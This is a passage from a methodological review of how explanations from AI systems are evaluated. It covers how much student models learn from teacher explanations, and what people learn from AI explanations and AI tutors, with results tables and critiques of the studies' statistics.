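| Highlights | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews, attention regularisation | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews, multitask learning |
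|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| A code for the label | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The code that revealed the label lowered the BERT student's accuracy by almost 9 points, and Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their measure is hard to game. The BiLSTM results support this conclusion less. The code raised that student's accuracy by 6.3 points, slightly more than LIME did, and random words raised it by 4.7. The paper marks neither gain as statistically significant, and with 8,000 reviews the code raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Still, the BiLSTM may have benefited simply from having a second task, whatever the highlights contained.

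A student trained with random highlights is therefore a better baseline than one trained with none. Against that baseline, the attention method improved the BERT student by 3.3 points and the BiLSTM student by 2.3, while LIME improved them by 0.7 and 1.3.

The attention method did well with multitask learning as well as with attention regularisation. With multitask learning, it was the best method for the BiLSTM when there were 8,000 reviews. The researchers cite the multitask results in response to the concern that attention regularisation might favour the attention method, since it trains the student to match a set of attention weights.

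They also checked whether different students ranked the methods in the same order, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average across combinations of student and learning method was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that two set-ups agreed on which of two attribution methods was better about three-quarters of the time. That is enough agreement to separate the best methods from the worst, but results from one student can't settle close comparisons.

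Agreement with two earlier fidelity metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, was lower, at 0.39. Sufficiency measures how much the teacher's output changes when it receives only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when it receives the text without them. LIME came first on both, although it was among the least useful methods for students. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the metrics favour LIME because it also deletes words and observes the effect. It's also possible that LIME's highlights are faithful but hard for a student to learn from, and these results don't show which explanation is right.

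### The same test with people

The researchers also tried the method on 30 online workers. Each worker studied 40 film reviews with the teacher's labels and highlights, then guessed how the teacher had labelled 20 reviews without highlights. The teacher had mislabelled half the reviews, so workers could not do well just by judging the reviews correctly. Average accuracy was 68% for workers who had studied LIME's highlights, 69% for the attention method and 75% for random words. None of the differences was significant.

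These results don't establish that random highlights are better. If each group had ten people and the researchers used an ordinary t-test, their p-value of .14 for attention implies a 95% confidence interval from about 14 points worse than random words to 2 points better. The interval for LIME is wider, from about 22 points worse to 8 points better.

The results are some evidence against a large benefit from the attention method for people who have seen only 40 examples. But the study could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points, which is about what the student models gained. It also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any of the highlights helped. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to learn a model's behaviour from a few fixed examples, and that future studies could let them test the model on their own inputs. No human results yet support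 the student models' ranking.

### Designing the artificial learner around a human study

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* uses a model to screen explanations before a planned human study. The researcher decides what participants will see and what question they will answer, then trains a model to answer the same question from the same information. If the model can't learn to do this with a given kind of explanation, people probably can't either, so the researcher can leave that kind out of the study.

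The paper tested this on three questions. For two of them, its authors ran their own human studies, with 20 people for each kind of explanation. One was whether a system's output would rise if a particular feature increased. The other was whether the system's training data contained a particular error, in which someone had filled in missing values with the average. SHAP, one of the methods tested, scores features using Shapley values.

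| Question | Explanation | Artificial learner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Would the output rise? | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Would the output rise? | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Did the data contain the error? | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Did the data contain the error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Did the data contain the error? | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

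Both the artificial learner and people did much better with LIME on the first question and with SHAP on the second. A general ranking of explanation methods would have hidden this reversal. However, the learner's accuracy did not predict people's accuracy well, and small differences did not carry over. On the first question, the learner scored 4.6 points higher with SHAP than with no explanation, while people scored 7.2 points lower, though the drop for people was not significant.

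Unlike Pruthi and colleagues' student, this learner sees explanations during the test. That is reasonable when the explanation is supposed to reveal the answer, such as an error in the training data, but it is a problem for the third question, where the learner had to predict the system's output. With LIME's explanations and 100 training examples, the learner scored 100%, which it could have done by reading the output from the explanation. The paper recommends using the method to choose what to test on people, not to replace those tests, and three questions are enough to support that modest use.

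### Imitating the teacher or getting the right answer

A student can agree with its teacher more often because it has learned how the teacher works or because it has become better at the task, and training value does not separate the two. In the experiment with human highlights, agreeing with the teacher was the same as getting the task right, because people's labels also served as the correct answers.

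Agreeing with the teacher and judging reviews correctly were nearly the same when the teacher was a model. The teacher labelled 93.5% of reviews correctly, so a student that judged every review correctly would have agreed with it about 93.5% of the time, even if it knew nothing about this teacher. The attention method raised the BERT student's agreement from 91.5% to 93.9%, and most of that rise could have come from judging reviews better. Highlighting "poorly acted" would help a student learn to recognise a negative review whichever classifier had labelled it. With 2,000 reviews, the student's agreement reached 95.2%, so it must have copied some of the teacher's mistakes.

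Researchers could separate the two effects by also reporting how often the student agrees with the teacher on cases the teacher gets wrong. This matters most to someone looking for a system's faults, who needs to know what is unusual about it. A developer who wants a small, accurate model may not care whether it shares the teacher's errors. Most research on training language models with written reasoning measures only how often the student answers correctly. In their student experiment, Hong and Roth instead scored the student on how well it reproduced a particular model's answers.

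### Explanations optimised for the student

If training value measures quality, an obvious next step is to produce explanations that maximise it. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, did this with an adjustable version of the attention method. Their teacher for film reviews had 48 attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the words. The explainer combines the heads, and the researchers trained it to find the most useful combination. They repeated two steps:

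1. Update the student using the teacher's labels and the current explanations.
2. Test the student without explanations, then adjust the importance of each head to reduce its disagreement with the teacher.

With the same teacher and 1,000 reviews, students' predictions matched the teacher's 83.4% of the time without explanations, 85.7% with explanations that averaged all the heads equally, and 92.6% with the optimised explanations. Gains on image classification were much smaller, at about 1 to 2 points.

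Integrated gradients, one of the best methods in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, lowered the student's accuracy here from 83.4% without explanations to 81.8% with them. The two teams used different models and trained their students differently, so both results could be correct, but they don't show that the method is good in general.

The optimised explanations also looked more human. They matched people's highlights better than the equal average did (0.73 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and three volunteers ranked them first for images. Fernandes and colleagues present this as a further strength, but both tests measure plausibility, and the researchers did not check fidelity separately. An explainer that learned to highlight the words that matter for judging any review would also produce human-looking highlights and better students. Fernandes and colleagues advise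 caution about judging explanations by simulation alone.

Withholding explanations during the test is especially important when researchers optimise the explanations themselves. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier system whose predictor could see explanations at test time. Its explainer sometimes learned to encode the label by highlighting only punctuation or very common words.

### Teachers trained to write useful explanations

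Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, applied a similar idea to written reasoning. Developers often train a small language model on the reasoning of a larger one, a process called distillation. The larger model has usually been trained to solve problems, which doesn't guarantee that it explains them well. Cetin and colleagues instead gave their teacher model both the problem and its solution, and trained it to write an explanation connecting them.

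The teacher's reward depended on how a student model responded to the explanation:

reward = *S* − λ*K*

*S* is high when the student, after reading the explanation, assigns a high probability to the correct solution. To calculate it, the researchers average the student's log probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) of the solution and add a weighted term for the lowest one. Without that term, the average could hide a single step to which the student assigns a very low probability.

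*K* measures how unlikely the explanation is for a student model given only the problem. At each token, the researchers compare the student's predictions with those of the teacher, which is also given the solution. They average the differences and add a weighted term for the largest. *K* lowers the teacher's reward for a sudden jump to the answer, because a student without the answer would give that jump a low probability. Without this penalty, the teacher could earn a high reward by repeating the solution.

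The teacher model had 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Student models of the same size were trained on its explanations of about 17,000 maths and coding problems, then evaluated on three tests in maths and science.

| What the student learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 39.2% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a far larger model | 46.6% |
| Explanations from a teacher trained with the full reward | 49.5% |
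| Explanations from a teacher trained without *K* | 34.1% |

Without *K*, students did worse with the explanations than with no training. Students did not see explanations in the final tests, but they did see them when the teacher's reward was calculated, so leakage could still make the explanations worse while the teacher was learning to write them.

The full reward predicted training value well. The researchers generated 16 explanations of each problem with an early version of the teacher, ranked them by reward, and trained 16 students on sets ranging from the best explanations to the worst. The correlation between a set's rank and its student's performance was above 0.89. But all 16 students started from the same model, so the reward may be less accurate for other student models.

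Some differences in quality would be obvious to a person. For example, R1's lower-reward reasoning included remarks about checking a result with a calculator, which the student didn't have. But Cetin and colleagues did not test whether people learned from the explanations. The explanations may teach well, but their training value is no evidence of fidelity, because the researchers gave the teacher the answer and the explanations therefore don't show how it reached one.

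### Meaningless reasoning that still helps

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student model learns from written reasoning because the reasoning makes sense. The researchers trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before each solution, the training data included a trace (a written record of steps) from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the most promising square and adds its neighbours to a list of squares to try. Each step follows fixed rules, so the researchers could check automatically whether a trace was valid.

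They then swapped the traces between mazes, so each problem kept its correct solution but the trace before it described a search through an unrelated maze. After training on 500,000 mazes, models that learned from solutions alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models that learned from correct traces and 83.3% for models that learned from swapped ones. Using the training value formula with correct solutions in place of the teacher's labels, the training value was 69.9 points for correct traces and 73.3 for swapped ones.

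The difference was larger for models trained on a second kind of maze. On cave-like mazes unlike those in their training data, the models trained on correct traces solved 62.1%, while those trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace.

The researchers also swapped only some of the traces, in a smaller set of 50,000 mazes. Swapping a few lowered accuracy, but as the share increased, accuracy rose until it matched or exceeded the result with correct traces. This casts doubt on the check that Pruthi and colleagues ran by deleting highlights. Valmeekam and colleagues' measure would have passed a test with mild corruption, even though completely irrelevant traces received a top score.

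Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of traces matters more than their meaning. *Position* (2025), from the same research group at Arizona State University, likewise argues that traces may help by giving the model a regular pattern to fit. The maze models write a trace before each answer, which gives them extra computation, whereas the review classifiers in Pruthi and colleagues' protocol answer immediately. Meaningless highlights may therefore be less useful than meaningless traces.

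### When content and order matter

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found clearer limits in a mathematics experiment, reported in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters on about 4,600 pieces of another model's reasoning, which they altered in various ways. The table gives the trained model's average score on four maths tests.

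| Reasoning in the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (no additional training) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered, with correct answers | 66.3% |
| Reasoning that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final written solution | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The results for shuffled and deleted steps support the claim about structure. The claim about content is too strong, since replacing all the digits destroyed the model's ability to do maths. Reasoning that reaches a wrong answer may also contain many correct steps, so it is not meaningless. The tests are also small, and three fewer correct answers in a 30-question competition account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost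 by training on wrong answers.

The maze and maths results conflict less than they seem to. A swapped maze trace is irrelevant to its problem, but its steps still follow a sensible order, whereas shuffled maths reasoning does not. In both experiments, even a lot of false content did little harm to student models when the steps were in a coherent order. The students' starting abilities also differed. The maze models were trained from scratch, while the maths model could already solve over half the problems and perhaps only needed to learn to check its work and try again.

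In ordinary question answering, the results were mixed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models on short traces that named the type of question and the relevant facts. One question was where else a man had worked while employed at a particular university. The correct trace stated that his job at a museum had covered the same years, while the incorrect trace cited a job at the wrong time. Both versions ended with the right answer.

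| Questions about | Student | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping events | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping events | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Simple reading puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
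| Simple reading puzzles | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, including the one with the largest model, and worse in the other three. In those three, a researcher who relied on training value would have preferred false explanations to true ones. Correct traces did better than no traces only for web searches, so in most cases the researcher would have concluded that true explanations were useless.

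### Traces that people find easy to follow

Bhambri and colleagues also compared training value with people's ratings. They used four kinds of trace for the questions about overlapping events: DeepSeek R1's original reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, and the short correct traces. They hired 100 people, showed each person five examples of one kind, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The table gives their ratings of whether the trace helped them understand the model's conclusion and how mentally demanding the task was.

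| Trace | Helped me understand | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's original reasoning | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Short correct trace | 4.86 | 2.31 |

R1's original reasoning had the lowest ratings but trained the most accurate students for three of the four models tested. The short correct traces had the highest ratings and trained the least accurate students. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design training data separately from explanations for users.

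The difference in ratings is large. An earlier report of the same study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), gives a p-value of .00014 for the difference between R1's reasoning and the short traces on the question about understanding. The reporting is careless in places. The earlier report gives the number of participants as 100 in one place and 125 in another, and both papers call the ratings medians, although values such as 4.86 look more like averages.

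The bigger limitation is that the traces differed greatly in length. R1's reasoning is long and wandering, which tires readers but gives a student model more text to learn from. The short traces follow a template of a sentence or two. Participants also rated their own understanding, and the study didn't test whether they could predict the model or answer new questions. The study shows that training value and perceived clarity can rank explanations in opposite orders, but not whether a patient reader would also learn more from the long reasoning.

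One experiment suggests that length or detail can matter even when teachers are equally accurate. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, one of them further trained to reason more briefly. They scored 58.98% and 58.92%. Using the brief one lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. The paper attributes this drop to a smaller student's need for intermediate steps that a capable teacher can skip. Novices may also need those steps, but a 2-point change in one student model is weak evidence about how much detail a person needs.

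## Learning gains in people

Researchers can also measure the learning gain from an explanation by testing people before and after they read it. As with prediction tests, people can't improve their scores just by liking the explanation. But scores can rise for many reasons besides a good explanation, and people can learn a lot from a system's explanations without learning how the system works.

### How a learning experiment works

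Suppose a researcher wants to compare two explanations of a type of probability problem. Participants take a pre-test of what they already know. The researcher then randomly assigns each of them to read one of the explanations or to join a control group, which might see only the correct answers. Everyone takes a post-test without help. The post-test should include transfer problems, as in the AXIS experiment, so that people can't succeed just by copying the example. Another test some days later measures how much they remember.

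The simplest score is the raw gain, where "pre" and "post" are the shares of questions answered correctly:

raw gain = post − pre

Hake's normalised gain, named after the physics education researcher Richard Hake, divides the raw gain by the room for improvement, as Mayne and colleagues did for predictions:

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

The two scores can rank a pair of explanations differently:

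| | Pre-test | Post-test | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 40% | 64% | 24 points | 24/60 = 0.40 |
| Explanation B | 70% | 88% | 18 points | 18/30 = 0.60 |

Explanation A added more correct answers, but B removed a larger share of the errors. We can't tell from either score which is better, because B's readers knew more to begin with. They may have been quicker learners, or they may have had only the hardest questions left to get right. If both groups had started with the same average, the two formulas would have ranked them the same way. A disagreement is therefore a sign that the groups weren't comparable. Researchers can make this unlikely by randomly assigning enough people to each group.

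### Learning the subject and learning the system

A person who reads an explanation of a system's answer may learn about the subject, such as algebra or chess, or about how the system behaves. Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a Viceroy, a butterfly that looks much like a Monarch. The explanation is that Viceroys have a black line across their hind wings, which is true. But the classifier learned to rely on willow leaves, because most of the Viceroys in its training photographs were sitting on them.

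Someone who reads the explanation will get better at telling the two species apart. If they then see a Monarch on a willow, they will correctly call it a Monarch but wrongly expect the classifier to do the same. A faithful explanation would mention the willow leaves. Its readers would predict the classifier correctly, but any who took it as advice about butterflies would make more mistakes. Readers of the unfaithful explanation would therefore score higher on a test about butterflies but lower on a test of predicting the classifier, so learning gains in the subject are no evidence of fidelity.

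### Explanations with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from the explanations they see while making decisions. Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one nutrition fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times, with different meals: once as a pre-test, once with some kind of help and once as a post-test.

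In the first experiment, a simulated AI recommended a meal and explained why. In the second, people answered before seeing the recommendation and explanation, and could then change their answer. In the third, people saw the explanation but no recommendation, so they had to work out which meal it favoured. Each experiment had 221 to 268 participants, who also answered some questions where the only feedback was "Correct" or "Not quite".

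Gajos and Mamykina used a version of the normalised gain. When a person's score fell, they divided the fall by the pre-test score instead of by the room for improvement. The table gives the average scores.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning with "Correct" or "Not quite" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
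| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions while it was available, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than the feedback "Correct" or "Not quite". A replication with a new sample gave the same result.

The last column shows why a pre-test can't replace a control group. Each person's score in a condition was based on fewer than three facts on average. With so few questions, the formula can produce a positive average by chance. For example, someone who always had a 70% chance of being right would have an average score of about 0.08 on two questions without learning anything.

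In every experiment, people also answered some questions unaided and then saw whether they were right, together with the same kind of explanation. They learned well from this, with scores of 0.320 to 0.354. In the first experiment, identical explanations taught people almost nothing when they came with a recommendation, so the content of the explanations was not the problem. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who have a recommendation can act on it without thinking about the reason.

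A low learning gain can therefore mean that an explanation is bad or that people did not need to read it. A researcher who compares two explanation methods should keep everything else the same, including whether and when people see the answer. Learning gains also depend on the reader. In the third experiment and its replication, people who said they enjoyed mental effort scored 0.388 with the explanation alone, while those who enjoyed mental effort less scored 0.255.

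The study is limited because the AI was always right, the decisions had no consequences, and participants took the post-test within minutes. In the explanation-only condition, arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation, whereas in the other AI conditions they pointed to the recommended answer, which may account for some of the difference. The study also measured only what people learned about food, since no real system produced the recommendations.

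### Butterflies, eye scans and chess

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) used explanations from a real neural network. Online workers learned to identify five species of butterfly, three retinal conditions in eye scans, or three handwritten Chinese characters. They classified 20 images and saw the correct label after each one. Some also saw a heatmap of the regions that the network associated with that label. All the workers then classified 20 new images without feedback.

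The clearest test of the heatmaps comes from the groups that saw randomly chosen images:

| Task | Correct label only | Correct label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| Eye scans | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% |

Each group had about 40 people, so the 2-point difference for butterflies could easily be due to chance. The other two differences are larger and suggest that heatmaps can help novices. There was no pre-test, but random assignment makes large differences in prior knowledge unlikely. Everyone had to wait at least two seconds before moving on but could take longer, so the heatmaps may also have made people spend more time looking at the images.

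Mac Aodha and colleagues also developed a program that chose which images to show, favouring typical images with clear heatmaps. It did best on eye scans, at 72.4%, but on Chinese characters it scored only 46.4%, worse than random images without heatmaps. One of the first images it chose was an unusually hard example, which may have misled learners. When the researchers gave the program people's judgements of which characters looked alike and which heatmaps were clear, the score rose to 65.4%. Learners saw heatmaps both times, so a researcher who tested only the first version might have wrongly blamed the heatmaps for the low score.

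These heatmaps could teach people because the network relied on features that really distinguish the categories. A faithful heatmap from the classifier that relied on willow leaves would have taught people to look at the leaves.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach experts something new using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that distinguished the moves it chose from weaker ones it had considered. They kept the patterns that an earlier, weaker version could learn from examples and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

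Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these patterns. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation, and solved new puzzles based on the same patterns.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 patterns, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per pattern with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The usual calculation would give at least 0.3 for 8 improvements, 3 ties and 2 declines. The average improvement would still be more than twice the standard error, so the result is unlikely to be pure chance.

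The cause of the improvement is less clear, because no grandmaster served as a control. Seeing any of AlphaZero's games might have encouraged the grandmasters to consider more unusual moves, whether or not they had understood a particular pattern. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. They did include a control for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when trained on examples of a pattern. Giving some grandmasters random positions would have provided the same check, though it is hard to recruit enough players at that level for two groups.

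The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores can't show whether participants learned chess or learned to predict AlphaZero, although the two are close when the system plays so well. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Trials of AI tutors

Many more people now learn from chatbots than from heatmaps, and the evidence on whether they benefit is mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined the results of 14 other studies and found that AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. It also notes that existing studies are hard to interpret, because many tested specially designed tutors rather than ordinary chatbots, and some compared AI with another form of teaching rather than with students'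 usual ways of studying.

In one of the more careful recent trials, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Only some of the students could use AI. All of them then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = .068). Some students broke the rules during the first test, more often in the AI group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the initial gain. They observed no violations in the second test.

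The students most often used AI to explain concepts, but many also used it to write. A week later, those who had used it only to support their own work scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group, and those who had used it only to do the work for them scored 0.24 below. Neither difference was significant, the second group probably had fewer than ten students, and the students chose how to use the AI. Contractor and Reyes summarise better evidence from six experiments, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards more active uses of the same AI tool. This raised later test scores in four of the experiments.

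The LearnLM team at Google and the learning platform Eedi compared an AI tutor with human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got a maths question wrong, the platform gave a written hint or started a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, an AI model whose messages a human tutor checked and could rewrite.

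| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on at least one later question on the topic, or on the second attempt | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most informative because pupils had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may be equally good. Human supervisors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest, so the trial compared a person working with AI to a person working alone.

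KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports a larger effect, from a trial that Kestin and colleagues published in 2025. The trial had fewer than 200 students, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor in their rooms as in their usual physics class, and in less time. But the tutor and the class differed in many ways besides their explanations, such as whether students could work at their own pace.

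Studies that change only the text of the help are more useful for judging explanations. The 2024 paper *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* did this with 274 people across four areas of maths. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. ChatGPT's hints produced higher gains than human tutors' hints in all four areas, but the differences were not statistically significant. "Equivalent" in the title is too strong, since a study with too few participants can miss a real difference.

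### Better scores for other reasons

Performance during practice is a poor measure of learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT. It raised practice scores by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, students scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The other version, which gave hints designed by teachers, raised practice scores by 127%. It largely avoided the later loss, but the large gain in practice did not carry over once students worked without it.

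In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor for mathematical proofs improved homework scores among 148 students. They had the tutor while they did the homework, so the improvement may show only that it helped them finish. Students who often used its feedback on their proofs also tended to do better in the final exam. That is closer to a test of learning, but the students chose how much to use the feedback.

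Study time is another possible cause. If people spend ten minutes on one explanation and two on another, they may learn more from the first only because they studied it for longer. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit, and the groups spent almost the same time. In ordinary study, AI can reduce how long people study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) examined 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, an online maths platform. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' learning time on word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, fell by 26.9%. A laboratory study that fixes study time can show what people learn per minute with AI, but not whether they would study for as long at home.

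People may also do well because they have seen the answer. In the LearnLM trial, pupils retried the same multiple-choice question after talking to a tutor, so some may have known which option to pick without understanding their mistake. Even a pupil who ignored the help and guessed among the three remaining options would have been right a third of the time.

The trial's second measure had a ceiling effect, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show differences. Pupils scored 94.9% with human tutors and 95.4% with LearnLM, so even a perfect tutor could have raised scores by only about 5 points. Random guessing would have produced 66.7%, since pupils had several chances. A harder test might have revealed a difference.

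Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) note in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* that past research has found people can learn more from producing an explanation than from receiving one. A poor explanation might therefore lead to a large learning gain if its gaps made readers work out the reason for themselves. This may be why people learned from the explanation alone in Gajos and Mamykina's third experiment, where they had to connect the stated fact to the right meal. Researchers could check for this by asking a control group to explain the correct answer without giving them an explanation.

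A test can also match one explanation too closely. If an explanation of probability uses coloured balls and so does every test question, its readers may recognise the pattern without understanding the idea, and readers of an equally good explanation about dice would be at a disadvantage. The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the explainer write the test. In Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, the test writer worked from a list of learning objectives without access to the teaching materials, and the instructors did not see the test.

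It is hard to tell from published averages how much these choices matter. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between measurement tools or between shorter and longer interventions. But the studies it pooled also differed in their subjects and tasks, which could hide the effect of a poor test. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the same students did better on one measure and worse on another.

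### What learners feel they have learned

Deslauriers and colleagues compared what students learned with what they felt they had learned. In two introductory physics courses at Harvard, they randomly divided students into two groups for two classes. In one class, the first group listened to a lecture while the second tried the problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solution. In the next class, on a different topic, the groups swapped methods. Both groups received the same handouts and solutions.

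The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a multiple-choice test after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture made the material seem easy. Both kinds of class used the same solutions, so students' ratings would have favoured the lectures, where the same explanation taught them less.

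Other researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The study compared existing classes, so the students or instructors may have differed in other ways.

The gap between perceived and actual learning doesn't always go in this direction. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial with a similar design, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The paper suggests that they may have judged their own learning better because they already had degrees and a year of medical school, or that the subject may have made the difference. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised test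 scores, but students rated their own knowledge almost the same with and without it, so a survey would not have revealed the gain.

Researchers therefore can't correct ratings of learning by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. They need to test what people learned, at least until they know how ratings compare with test results for a particular group and kind of explanation.

### A classroom study of explainable AI

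*Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource* (Chen, 2026) reports preliminary results from a study that tried to isolate the value of explanations. Seventy-two students took three half-hour online lessons in R, a programming language for statistics. Chen randomly assigned 24 to each of three groups: no AI, an AI that gave short answers, and an AI that explained its answers step by step.

For example, a student might ask why R could not calculate the average of a list of numbers. The first AI would supply a corrected line of code. The second would explain that the list has missing values, that R includes missing values in its calculations by default, and that the corrected code makes R ignore them.

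After adjusting for pre-test scores, Chen found that students given the stepwise explanations scored 3.37 points higher on a test of understanding than those given short answers (p = .031), and 3.53 points higher than those with no AI (p = .025). The short-answer and no-AI groups differed by only 0.16 points. Comparing the two AIs is the study's main strength, because otherwise any benefit could have come from just having an AI to ask.

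The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a rough 95% range of 0.8 to 6.0 points based on the standard error of 1.30. The reported statistics suggest that the analysis covered 69 students, not 72, and data collection was still under way. Chen presents the findings as preliminary and calls for a larger study.

The explanations were also longer than the short answers, so they may have helped because of their content, because students spent more time reading them, or because they prompted students to think through the problem. A fourth group could have received equally long text with no useful reasons, like the placebos in Shymanski and colleagues' experiments. Chen wrote the study's test, in which students had to interpret code, predict its output and explain its logic. These are reasonable skills to test, but students who had read stepwise explanations of code had already practised them.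 An independently written test, repeated some weeks later, would show whether the benefit was broader and whether it lasted.

The study's relevance to explainable AI is also unclear, because the AI built its explanations from templates that followed the teaching materials. They explained how R works, not how the AI had chosen its answer. Two instructors checked a sample for accuracy, but nobody systematically assessed whether the full set was clear or faithful. If the benefit holds up, it will be good evidence that stepwise explanations help beginners learn R, but it won't show whether they help people understand the AI.

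### Explanations as learning materials

In a position paper written for a 2023 conference and posted online in April 2026, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty propose treating AI explanations as learning materials. They argue that people have always used explanations mainly to learn, and that modern AI systems may be too complex for anyone to explain completely. Designers should therefore decide what a user needs to learn, then test whether the explanation teaches it.

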